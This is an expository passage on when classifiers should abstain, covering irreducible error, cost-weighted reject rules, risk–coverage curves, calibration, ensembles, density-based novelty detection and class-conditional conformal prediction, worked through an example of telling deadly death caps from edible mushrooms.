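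The correction can't supply evidence that the voters missed, so the estimate will still be too high if a model can distinguish two groups of photographs that look the same to people. Ushio and colleagues give an extreme example. When two classes are equally common, assigning 50% to every case is perfectly calibrated, but it implies an irreducible error of 50% even if the classes don't overlap.

Other methods use true labels without any votes. Nearest-neighbour methods measure how often the most similar cases have different labels. Dai and colleagues tested two of these methods on invented tasks with known answers. Even with 4,000 cases, the estimated range often lay entirely above the true error, apparently because the nearest cases were still not similar enough. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) found that the accuracy of such estimates varied significantly with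 the test scenario and the number of features.

Chowdhury and colleagues instead estimate the ceiling on accuracy from a model's own probabilities for cases outside its training data. This estimate can be too low. When they predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital, logistic regression, a simple model, had a balanced accuracy of 60.2%, and its probabilities implied a ceiling of 60.6%. Gradient boosting then reached 62.2% on the same records. Anyone who had tried only logistic regression would have concluded that the records held no more evidence. The researchers therefore treat a ceiling as provisional if it is still rising as the training data grow.

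A model's error on new cases with reliable labels is the more dependable figure, because the irreducible error can't be higher, apart from sampling error. It is much harder to prove that the irreducible error is nearly that high, except in small tables, where identical rows with different labels show directly that the classes overlap.

### Choosing what to measure next

Irreducible error counts every mistake equally, so it can be tiny when the dangerous class is rare. If one mushroom in a thousand is a death cap, labelling every mushroom edible gives an error of 0.1%, so the irreducible error can't exceed 0.1% even if the photographs contain no useful evidence. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) therefore estimates the lowest possible balanced error, where balanced error is the average of the error rates for the two classes. If the photographs are useless, that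 minimum is 50%. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) extends the soft-label method to mistakes with unequal costs.

Whether another measurement is worthwhile also depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Suppose, in the example with two features, that a false-safe error does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. With the colour score alone, the best rule is to label practically every mushroom dangerous. Half of them are harmless, so the average harm per mushroom is half that of a false alarm. With the stem measurement added, the best rule misses about 0.1% of the dangerous mushrooms and rejects 45% of the harmless ones, which lowers the average harm to 0.28 of a false alarm. Digging up the stem is therefore worthwhile if doing so is less than about a fifth as bad as a false alarm.

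The general rule is:

value of a test = expected harm of the best decision now − average expected harm of the best decision after the test

Decision theorists call this the expected value of sample information, and Bickford Smith and colleagues use it as the basis for their alternative to the aleatoric and epistemic labels. They measure uncertainty as the loss a person expects from the best available action, and the usefulness of new data as the expected fall in that loss. The best test is the one whose value most exceeds its drawbacks, including its price and the delay it causes. A spore print is slow, which counts against it.

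A test has value only if some result would change the decision. Chowdhury and colleagues prove this for plain error, where a new feature helps only if it moves the probability for some cases across 50%. When one mistake is far worse than the other, the probability has to cross a much stricter threshold. In an invented example, a mushroom has a 2% chance of being a death cap, and eating one does 10,000 times as much harm as discarding an edible mushroom. The label "edible" is then justified only if the chance of a death cap is below about 0.01%. Two checks are available, and edible mushrooms always pass both:

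| Check | Death caps it misses | Chance of a death cap if the mushroom passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking for a cup | 5% | 0.1% |
| Looking at the gills | 1% | 0.02% |
| Both, if their misses are independent | 0.05% | 0.001% |

The two checks change the decision only when used together, so someone who judged them one at a time would give each a value of zero and reject both.

The answer is only as accurate as the predicted test results. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that estimates of this kind rely on the model's ability to simulate data it hasn't seen. If the training records came from experts who carefully dug up every stem, the model will overestimate how often an ordinary picker finds the cup. The two checks may also fail together, for instance on a badly damaged specimen, and the chance of a death cap would then be higher than 0.001%.

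## When abstaining is the better decision

A model should abstain when referring a case does less harm, on average, than acting on either label. Let p be the probability that a mushroom is dangerous, L the harm from a false-safe error, F the harm from a false alarm, and r the harm from referral, such as a trip to an expert who examines the whole mushroom. L, F and r measure how much worse things turn out than if the forager had known the species from the start.

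Answering "safe" costs pL on average, and answering "dangerous" costs (1 − p)F. Referral costs r in either case, if the expert is always right. The best choice is therefore:

- "safe" if pL ≤ r
- "dangerous" if (1 − p)F ≤ r
- referral otherwise

In the example with two checks, the losses were L = 10,000 and F = 1. If a referral is a fifth as bad as losing an edible find, then r = 0.2. "Safe" then requires p to be at most 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000, and "dangerous" requires p to be at least 80%. Everything in between goes to the expert. That includes a mushroom with a 0.1% chance of being a death cap, because eating it has an expected loss of 10. It also includes one with a 70% chance, because discarding it has an expected loss of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for a referral.

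If the loss from referral is greater than LF/(L + F), which is just under 1 here, one of the two labels always has a lower expected loss than referral. The highest probability of harm at which "safe" is the better label is then F/(L + F), which is the 0.01% from the example with two checks. When the loss from referral is low, that limit is five times stricter.

Experts also make mistakes. If the expert misses one death cap in a thousand, the expected loss from referral rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 10p. Throwing the mushroom away is then better than asking the expert once p exceeds about 7%.

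The reject option comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, designed a system with one channel for each character and another for rejecting illegible ones. It minimised the expected penalty of its decisions, given a penalty for each outcome. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how the error rate depends on the rejection rate. When all errors are equally bad and the penalty for a rejection is a fraction t of the penalty for an error, Chow's rule is to answer only if the most probable class has a probability of at least 1 − t. With t = 0.2, the machine would read a smudged letter as an "e" if it were at least 80% sure. That threshold is far too low for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject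 option classifiers*, extend the rule to any table of penalties. The classifier finds the label with the lowest expected penalty and abstains if that exceeds the penalty for abstaining.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out how to choose between two labels when one error is worse than the other. The best decision can be to act as if the less probable class were true. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment, and $20 through customer annoyance if it refuses a legitimate one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, and a $100 payment if it is above about 15%.

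### An accurate model that changes nothing

Now suppose the forager has no expert to ask. Of 10,000 finds, 2% are deadly, and a model catches 99% of those while passing 95% of the edible ones:

| Model's label | Deadly | Edible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 2 | 9,310 |
| Dangerous | 198 | 490 |

About 1 in 4,700 of the mushrooms labelled safe is deadly. If the forager knows only the label, eating a mushroom labelled safe has an expected loss of 2.15, while discarding it has a loss of about 1, so the forager should discard it. The forager should also discard the mushrooms labelled dangerous. The model therefore doesn't change the forager's decision, even though it catches 99% of the deadly mushrooms.

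The model is no more useful when an expert is available, because every mushroom should then go to the expert. Referral has a loss of 0.2, which is lower than the expected loss from eating a mushroom labelled safe. It is also lower than the average loss of 0.71 from discarding one labelled dangerous, since most mushrooms with that label are edible. For the "safe" label to justify eating a mushroom, the model would have to catch at least 99.53% of deadly mushrooms if no expert is available, and about 99.91% if one is. A model that gives each mushroom its own probability might do better, because some of the mushrooms it passes will be safer than average.

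The result also depends on the base rate. Without an expert, eating becomes the better choice when fewer than about 0.94% of finds are deadly. Inspection records from the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt, where foragers can have their finds checked, include years above and below that figure. *Pilzkontrollen 2024 durch das Kantonale Laboratorium Basel-Stadt* (2024) lists deadly species in 12 of 788 inspections in 2022, none of 175 in 2023 and 3 of 508 in 2024. For 2025, Kantonales Laboratorium Basel-Stadt (2025) reports two in about 470. One inspection can cover many mushrooms, so the share of individual mushrooms that are deadly may be quite different. A forager without an expert who doesn't know the local base rate to within a factor of two can't tell whether eating or abstaining is the better choice.

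### How many tests a "safe" label needs

Without an expert, the losses in the example require that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 of the mushrooms labelled safe are deadly. To show this directly, a developer could collect mushrooms that the model labels safe and have someone confirm each species. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding no deadly mushroom among n of them would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches about 30,000. So the developer would have to test about 30,000 independent mushrooms and find no deadly ones to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

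Doctors call this calculation the rule of three. If something has not happened in n cases, its rate could still be as high as 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a particular disaster, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can rule out only death rates above about 1%.

Small tests can look reassuring because rare errors seldom show up in them. If 1 in 10,000 mushrooms is deadly, a test of 1,000 will include no deadly ones about 90% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar calculation about testing AI models for harmful output. After 520 harmless responses in a row, the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 fall by only about a quarter.

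Even 30,000 tests may be too few to support the claim for a good model. If the model's true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 tests. After one error, the developer would need about 47,000 tests in total. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a planning formula in which the number of tests is proportional to the expected error rate and inversely proportional to the square of the margin of error. For an expected rate of 1 in 20,000 and a margin of the same size, the formula gives about 77,000 tests.

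A smaller test uses only deadly mushrooms. In the example with a 2% base rate, the model has to miss fewer than 0.47% of them, so testing about 640 without a miss would be enough. But the developer must then know the base rate and the share of edible mushrooms that the model passes. If deadly mushrooms turn out to be twice as common as assumed, the 640 tests no longer justify the label.

Any estimate of expected harm needs tests that resemble the cases the model will receive. The tests must also be independent, and ten photographs of one death cap count as little more than one test. A developer who checks the results after every batch and stops as soon as they look good gets extra chances to succeed by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit on the probability that the next case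 will reveal a kind of failure that testing has not yet found, much as a naturalist might estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to an unseen species. The limit stays valid however often the developer checks the results.

### Risk and coverage

Researchers call a classifier that can abstain a selective classifier. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe it as a pair of functions, one that chooses a label and one that decides whether to give it. They judge the pair by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk:

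selective risk = average loss on the cases it answers

If every error counts as 1, selective risk is the error rate on the cases the model answers. To draw a risk–coverage curve, a researcher ranks the test cases from most to least confident and calculates the error rate as the model answers more of them. For example, a model might make 1 error on the 60 photographs it classifies most confidently, 4 on the top 80 and 15 on all 100. Its error rate then rises from 1.7% at 60% coverage to 5% at 80% and 15% at full coverage.

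A developer can choose a maximum error rate and use the curve to answer as many cases as possible within it, without deciding how bad a referral is compared with an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, automated this for networks that had already been trained. They measured confidence by the probability of the most likely class and searched for a threshold using labelled images that the network had not trained on. For each threshold, they calculated an upper limit on the true error rate instead of relying on the observed one. The table gives the share of new test images that their networks answered when the method guaranteed a maximum error rate with 99.9% confidence.

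| Images | Coverage at 2% maximum error | Coverage at 5% maximum error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 21.3% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 25.9% | 48.8% |

These networks are old, and better ones would abstain less often. The guarantee also depends on the number of labelled images. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose their CIFAR-10 thresholds with about 5,000 images. With that many, they could not have guaranteed an error rate below roughly 0.2%, even if the network had made no mistakes. That is 20 times the rate the mushroom example allows.

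Another option is to fix the coverage and minimise the risk. This suits a mushroom inspector who can examine only 50 finds a day, because the model then has to answer the rest. Franc and colleagues prove that setting a penalty for each referral, a maximum risk or a minimum coverage leads to the same kind of strategy, in which the model ranks cases by the expected loss of its best answer and abstains above some threshold.

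An ordinary risk–coverage curve weights every mistake equally, so rare fatal errors barely affect it. Suppose a false-safe error is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and two apps each answer 8,000 of 10,000 cases. The first makes 80 false alarms and no false-safe errors, so its error rate is 1% and its weighted loss is 80. The second makes 8 false-safe errors and no false alarms, so its error rate is only 0.1% but its weighted loss is 80,000. Geifman and El-Yaniv studied only equally weighted errors and left controlling the two kinds separately as an open problem.

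The obvious correction is to plot average cost instead of the error rate. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) did this for five datasets and found that the cost of errors generally fell as the models abstained more. Giving costly examples more weight during training did not reliably help, and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, it raised the cost at every level of coverage. Elkan had recommended leaving the training data unchanged and applying the costs when turning the model's probabilities into decisions. Mushroom recognition contests also use cost-weighted scores.

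### Can anyone agree on the costs?

People disagree about how much worse a poisoning is than a lost meal. Franc and colleagues note that the penalties for errors and for abstaining may be in different physical units. Geifman and El-Yaniv say sensible penalties are hard to set for a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver.

The rule depends only on the ratios between the costs, and a rough ratio is often enough. In the example without an expert, the forager should discard mushrooms labelled safe as long as a poisoning is more than about 4,700 times as bad as losing an edible find. If an edible find is worth $10, setting L = 10,000 means valuing a poisoning at $100,000. At least one patient in ten dies, so this means valuing a death at no more than $1 million, which many people would consider too low. A higher value strengthens the case for discarding. F and r are harder to agree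 on, because a lost meal matters more to someone short of food and an expert may be hours away.

Any confidence threshold or maximum error rate implies a judgment about how much worse one outcome is than another. An app that answers "edible" whenever it is at least 99% sure accepts up to a 1% chance of poisoning. Under the three-way rule, this is right only if a poisoning is no more than 100 times as bad as a referral. With r = 0.2, that means treating a poisoning as no worse than losing 20 edible mushrooms. If the app states this ratio openly, users can at least object to it.

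### Isn't it safest always to abstain?

A model that never answers makes no errors, so a low error rate means little unless we also know the model's coverage, the share of inputs it answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes this point about language models and compares methods by their error rates at the same coverage.

The cost rule charges r for each referral, which discourages needless abstention. Referring all 10,000 finds in the example costs 2,000, and this is still the best policy with the model that catches 99% of deadly mushrooms. Relying on a much better model, one that misses only 1 in 10,000 deadly mushrooms and passes 95% of edible ones, would beat referring everything. Its false-safe errors have an expected cost of 200, and referring the 690 mushrooms it doesn't pass costs another 138. The total is 338, about a sixth of the cost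 of referring everything.

Demanding certainty can make a model useless even when the classes don't overlap. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a strategy that answers only when every candidate classifier that fits the training data gives the same label. If the correct classifier is among the candidates, it never makes a mistake. With a finite number of candidates, it also answers nearly all cases once it has enough training data. But for classifiers that separate classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, El-Yaniv and Wiener found a worst case in which any method that guarantees zero error must abstain on every case.

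### When the probabilities are wrong

The three-way rule needs an accurate estimate of p. Suppose a model gives a group of mushrooms a 0.001% chance of being deadly, but the true share is 0.1%. The estimated expected loss from eating one is 0.1, which is below the loss of 0.2 from referral, so the model answers "safe". The true expected loss is 10, or 50 times the loss from referral. The estimate is wrong by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would hardly affect an ordinary measure of calibration. Chow's proof assumed the probabilities were known exactly, and El-Yaniv and Wiener note that the rule may not give the best trade-off when they are estimated with errors.

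Some models produce probabilities that are systematically too extreme. Elkan's example is naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class. If several features of a mushroom tend to occur together, naive Bayes counts much the same evidence several times and becomes too confident. It often still ranks cases correctly, so Elkan suggests finding a threshold by experiment instead of taking the probabilities literally. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method also needs only a good ranking.

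Finding that threshold for deadly lookalikes takes a very large sample. To show that fewer than 1 in 50,000 of the mushrooms above a threshold are deadly, a developer needs about 150,000 independent, error-free tests. The model may also rank mushrooms badly, since it can be most confident about a death cap that looks exactly like a typical edible mushroom. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes abstaining because a case is ambiguous from abstaining because it is new. The second kind matters because a model may assign a tiny p to a species it has never seen, and under the cost rule, the forager would then eat it.

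## How a model can find the regions where it cannot tell

Dubuisson and Masson (1993) separated two reasons for a model to abstain. An input is ambiguous when it fits more than one known class, like a photograph from above that could show a death cap or a straw mushroom. An input is novel when it resembles none of the training examples. To detect novel inputs, Dubuisson and Masson proposed estimating density, meaning how common similar inputs were in the training data, and abstaining where it is low.

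A single test rarely detects both ambiguous inputs and inputs unlike the training data. Suppose again that mushrooms' colour scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless mushrooms and 1 for dangerous ones. A mushroom that scores 0.5 has a 50% chance of being dangerous, the most ambiguous case possible. But the training examples are densest at 0.5, so a density test would accept it. A mushroom that scores −6 is unlike anything in the training data, but it has a 99.8% chance of being harmless under the two curves, so an ambiguity test would accept it.

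As Hendrickx and colleagues explain, a novelty test only compares the input with the training data, so it can run as a filter in front of any classifier, but a test for ambiguity needs the classifier's output.

### Probabilities from one network

The most common scores come from the classifier's probabilities. The last layer of a network gives each class a number called a logit. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. A program can then calculate:

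- the highest probability
- the margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities
- the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each

The model abstains when the highest probability or the margin is too low, or when the entropy is too high.

These scores are only useful for decisions if the probabilities are roughly right, so developers usually calibrate them first. In temperature scaling, they divide every logit by the same number T, chosen to fit the labels of cases held out from training. If the logit for "death cap" is 5 below the logit for "field mushroom", softmax gives the death cap a probability of 0.7%, which rises to 7.6% with T = 2. With only two classes, temperature scaling never changes which mushrooms rank as safest, so it can't repair a bad ranking. Isotonic calibration, which Ushio and colleagues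 applied to people's votes, also works on a network's probabilities.

To check the result, researchers group the test cases by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap is the expected calibration error. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) reports an error of about 2 percentage points for a network trained on ImageNet. That is small by the usual standards, but 1,000 times the 0.002% limit for answering "safe" when an expert is available.

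Entropy and margin also don't depend on which classes the model is confusing. Suppose one photograph is equally likely to show a field mushroom or a straw mushroom, both edible, and another has a 97% chance of showing a field mushroom and a 3% chance of showing a death cap. The entropy is 1 bit for the harmless photograph and only 0.19 bits for the dangerous one. An app that abstained above 0.5 bits would abstain on the harmless photograph and label the dangerous one a field mushroom. For deadly lookalikes, it is better to add up the probabilities of all the dangerous classes and apply the cost rule to the total.

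### Labels of the nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour method compares the new photograph with labelled ones. The program passes the photograph through a trained network and records the output of a late layer, a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers called a feature vector. It then finds the 50 training photographs with the closest vectors and counts their labels. If 46 show field mushrooms and 4 show death caps, the photograph probably lies in a confusable region. A person can check this by looking at the 4 death cap photographs.

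The count is too coarse to justify eating a mushroom. With 50 neighbours, the smallest share above zero is 2%, so even if all 50 are edible, the risk could be far above the limit. A novel mushroom also has 50 nearest neighbours, however distant, and they may all be edible.

The program could abstain when even the closest training example is far away. But *Recognising when you don't know* points out that when data have many dimensions, almost any new point is far from the training data. Distances between feature vectors can work better than distances between raw measurements, but only if the network has learned the differences that matter.

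### Several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train on the same data from different random starting points. Each network gives its own probabilities for a new photograph, and the program averages them. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the networks + disagreement between them

High average entropy suggests ambiguity, because each network is unsure on its own. High disagreement suggests novelty, because the training data did not determine the answer and the networks gave different answers. The table shows three invented cases for an ensemble of four networks trained on only two classes, field mushroom and death cap.

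| Probability of a death cap from each network | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1%, 99%, 1%, 99% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The total is the same in the top two rows, but more labelled photographs might help only in the middle one. The bottom row could be an easy field mushroom, or it could be a death cap that all four networks misread in the same way. Networks trained on the same photographs often share blind spots, which disagreement between them can't reveal. Bickford Smith and colleagues showed that the split can also be inaccurate when training data are scarce.

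Even so, an ensemble can reveal novelty that a single network can miss. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that when two inputs have similar total entropy but the networks disagree more about one of them, at least some of the networks must be more certain about that input. A developer who trained only one of those more certain networks would see higher confidence on the less familiar input.

### Density in feature space

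Running several networks is slow, so Mukhoti and colleagues looked for a way to get both scores from one. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier under a constraint that limits how much each layer can stretch the differences between inputs.
2. Pass every training image through the network once and record its feature vector.
3. For each class, calculate the average vector and the spread around it, which together define a bell curve in many dimensions.
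4. For a new image, add up the heights of these curves at its feature vector, weighting each class by how common it is. The sum is the density.
5. If the density is low, treat the image as novel. If it is high, use the softmax entropy to decide whether the image is ambiguous.

The constraint in the first step and the connections that let information skip layers are meant to prevent feature collapse, in which a network gives novel inputs nearly the same feature vectors as familiar ones. When this happens, a novel input has a high density, so the test accepts it.

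An experiment with handwritten digits showed why the two scores should be separate. Mukhoti and colleagues built a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one and used each score to select images to label for training. The network trained on images selected by density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images. Selecting by softmax entropy never raised accuracy above about 50%, because it kept picking ambiguous digits, whose labels were of little use in training. A developer who collects more mushroom photographs could likewise waste effort labelling ambiguous ones.

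Researchers usually measure how well a score detects novelty by its AUROC, the chance that a random novel image scores as more novel than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect detection gives 100%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, density reached 97.9% on house numbers and softmax entropy 94.4%. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like the training images, the figures were 91.3% and 89.4%. On ImageNet-O, a set of novel images that Hendrycks and colleagues chose because ResNet-50 was confident about them, density reached 59.4%, an ensemble's disagreement 55.5% and softmax entropy 50.7%. This selection makes the set unusually hard for softmax, but the ImageNet-O results are more relevant here than the others because a deadly lookalike is also an image that a model confidently mistakes for something familiar.

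Software can lose the benefit of separate scores by using only one of them to decide which cases to answer. The documentation of *probly* (2026), a library of uncertainty methods, describes an implementation that provides both scores but no combined one. For this decision it falls back on softmax entropy, which ignores the density. An app built this way would need a separate test for novel inputs.

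### Flagging dangerous pairs in advance

The scores so far apply to one photograph at a time. A developer can also find out which classes a model tends to confuse before anyone uses it. A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted one, and each cell counts the test cases with that combination. Arino and Kikuta (2018), in *ClassSim*, turn it into a similarity between classes i and j:

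similarity = ½ × (share of i labelled j + share of j labelled i)

The result runs from 0, for classes that the model never confuses, to 1. Arino and Kikuta tested it on 11,803 web images in 16 classes. Sunrise and sunset had a similarity of 0.902 when each class had its own yes-or-no classifier, and 0.353 when a single classifier chose among all 16. Birds had a similarity of at most 0.05 to every other class. Similarities can therefore be compared between pairs of classes, but only when they come from the same type of classifier.

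Connecting every pair of classes whose similarity exceeds a threshold produces a graph of confusable classes. Arino and Kikuta used a threshold of 0.1 and trained a second set of classifiers to separate each class only from its close neighbours, which raised accuracy from 55.2% to 61.1%. In a graph of mushrooms, the most important connections join an edible species to a deadly one. If "field mushroom" is connected to "death cap", the app can ask for a photograph of the base of the stem whenever its answer would be "field mushroom", even when the classifier is very confident. People who have found ordinary field mushrooms would then have to take the extra photograph too.

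A similarity that averages the error rates in both directions can miss a deadly connection. Suppose a model labels 6 of 200 test death caps "field mushroom" but never labels a field mushroom "death cap". The similarity is only 0.015, well below 0.1, although the model misses 3% of death caps. It is safer to flag any pair in which the model has labeled the dangerous species as the harmless one. Even a pair with no such errors may need a flag, because 200 correct answers rule out only miss rates above about 1.5%. Developers can also add connections from field guides, which list lookalikes that the test set may not contain.

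### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true label. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, describe the standard version:

1. Take N labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to its true label.
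3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Here α is the share of sets that may miss the true label. With 999 cases and α = 2%, q is the 980th score. If that score is 0.9, the set includes every label the model gives a probability of at least 10%. On average, at least 98% of sets will contain the true label, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the 999. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces larger sets. Researchers call the share of sets that contain the true label "coverage". This section calls it "set coverage", because a selective classifier's coverage is the share of cases it answers.

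For mushrooms, a natural rule is to answer "edible" only if the prediction set contains at least one label and every label in it is an edible species. When there are two possible labels, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, treat a set containing both as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty. But an unknown species may not produce an empty set, because a model that confidently mistakes it for a field mushroom produces a set with one label.

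They also warn that the error rate among sets with a single label is not α. With two classes, a set that contains both labels always includes the correct one. If half of all sets contain both labels and none are empty, an α of 2% allows errors in 4% of the single-label sets, which are the ones people act on.

The bigger problem is that the standard guarantee holds only on average over all cases, not for each class. If 2% of mushrooms are deadly, and a model's sets always contain the true label for edible mushrooms but never for deadly ones, its set coverage is 0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 0% = 98%. The model meets the guarantee even though it misses every deadly mushroom. On ImageNet, with a target of 90%, Ding and colleagues found a set coverage of 89.8% overall, but 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

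The remedy is to calculate a separate threshold q for each class, using only that class's examples. On average, at least 1 − α of death caps will then produce a set that includes "death cap", and the app will abstain on them. The guarantee holds even if death caps become more common, as long as the photographs of them still come from the same source. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) tested separate thresholds on face photographs checked against the passport standard. For photographs that broke the rules, set coverage was only 82% with a shared threshold and 90% with separate thresholds, against a target of 90%.

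A strict guarantee needs many examples of the dangerous class. For 99.9% coverage, the position (n + 1) × 0.999 must exist in a list of n scores, so n must be at least 999. With fewer than 999 death cap photographs, the method includes "death cap" in every set and the app refers every mushroom. With exactly 999, q is the highest score, so one mislabelled or very odd photograph can set the threshold.

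The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that a developer might have collected. With 999 calibration examples, there is about a 14% chance that the true set coverage for death caps is below 99.8%, so the model would miss more than twice as many as intended.

Few species have that many spare photographs. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, report that the median class has three held-out examples in Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs, and two in iNaturalist-2018. Researchers have proposed several compromises, and each weakens the guarantee for the individual species:

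- Ding and colleagues pool classes whose scores behave similarly. The guarantee then applies to the pool, so a method that catches most deadly mushrooms could still miss one rare species.
- Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, let developers give chosen classes more weight, so that a deadly species enters a set at a lower probability. Only the overall guarantee remains.
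- Octadion and colleagues predict a threshold for a class with no calibration examples from the network's internal settings. On ImageNet, this raised the lowest set coverage of any such class by 5.8 percentage points, again with only the overall guarantee.

Octadion and colleagues also found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, nobody could show an improvement in the worst class, even with thresholds based on the true answers. A developer with 20 photographs of a deadly species therefore can't tell whether any of these compromises works for that species.

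### When the deadly twin is missing

The hardest case is a deadly species that is missing from the training data but looks like an edible one in it. The classifier in *Recognising when you don’t know* had this problem because it was trained on two genera that don't include the death cap, an *Amanita*. It still correctly called another *Amanita* inedible, the fly agaric, which is red with white spots. A developer who tested only the fly agaric might have concluded that the classifier could handle the whole genus.

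Suppose an app trained on field mushrooms but no *Amanita* receives a death cap photographed from above. Every method in this section can fail at once:

- Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, and "field mushroom" gets nearly all of it.
- The 50 nearest neighbours are all field mushrooms.
- The networks in an ensemble agree, because they learned from the same photographs.
- The density is high, because the feature vector falls among those of field mushrooms.
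- The confusion matrix has no row for death caps.
- A conformal set can't contain a label that the model doesn't have, and the guarantee doesn't apply to a species missing from the calibration data.

If a photograph of a deadly mushroom looks exactly like one of a field mushroom, no novelty test can detect it, because its features aren't new. Often, though, the photographs do differ, but the network never learned to represent the difference. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A novelty score based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without any feature that separates cats from dogs, so the two animals' feature vectors overlapped.

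Li and colleagues argue that this flaw has no easy fix. Distance scores measure whether the features are unusual, and probability scores measure whether the prediction is uncertain among the known labels, but neither measures whether the input belongs to a new class. To estimate how well the features could separate familiar from novel images at best, the researchers trained a simple classifier on features from both. Even with novel images in its training data, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets. It could draw only a linear boundary, so the features may contain somewhat more information than this test showed.

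Keeping only the features that best detected one set of novel images improved the distance score by more than 10 points on average. But features chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so a developer would have to know in advance which species was missing. Li and colleagues also tried ensembles, larger models and training on examples of an "unseen" class, and found that none solved the problem. Their argument is convincing for lookalikes, but it may be too sweeping overall, because existing scores often detect inputs that look very different from the training data.

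Results on open-set recognition, the task of classifying known classes while rejecting unknown ones, support the same conclusion. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that networks that classified known classes more accurately also tended to detect unknown ones better, with a correlation of 0.95 on the standard tests of the time. An ordinary, well-trained classifier that used its highest logit as the score did about as well as specialised methods.

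Vaze and colleagues then built a harder benchmark that sorts unknown classes by how similar they are to known ones. For birds, they compared species on 312 attributes, such as bill shape. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested newer training methods on the same benchmark. The table gives the AUROC of Vaze and colleagues' ordinary classifier and the best AUROC that Bahavan and colleagues obtained.

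| Study | Classes | Less similar unknown classes | More similar unknown classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaze and colleagues | Birds | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| Vaze and colleagues | Aircraft | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| Bahavan and colleagues | Birds | 83.2% | 72.6% |
| Bahavan and colleagues | Aircraft | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Bahavan and colleagues | Cars | 91.0% | 81.6% |

The two teams prepared their networks differently before training, so the newer figures don't show that detection methods got worse. In both studies, detection was clearly worse for unknown classes that resembled known ones. Bahavan and colleagues' new method usually changed the AUROC by about a point or less. A nearest-neighbour score did worse than plain softmax on the similar birds with every training method they tried.

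An AUROC of 73% is far too low for a safety check. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar birds followed bell curves of the same width, an app would have to reject about 93% of familiar birds to catch 99% of unfamiliar ones.

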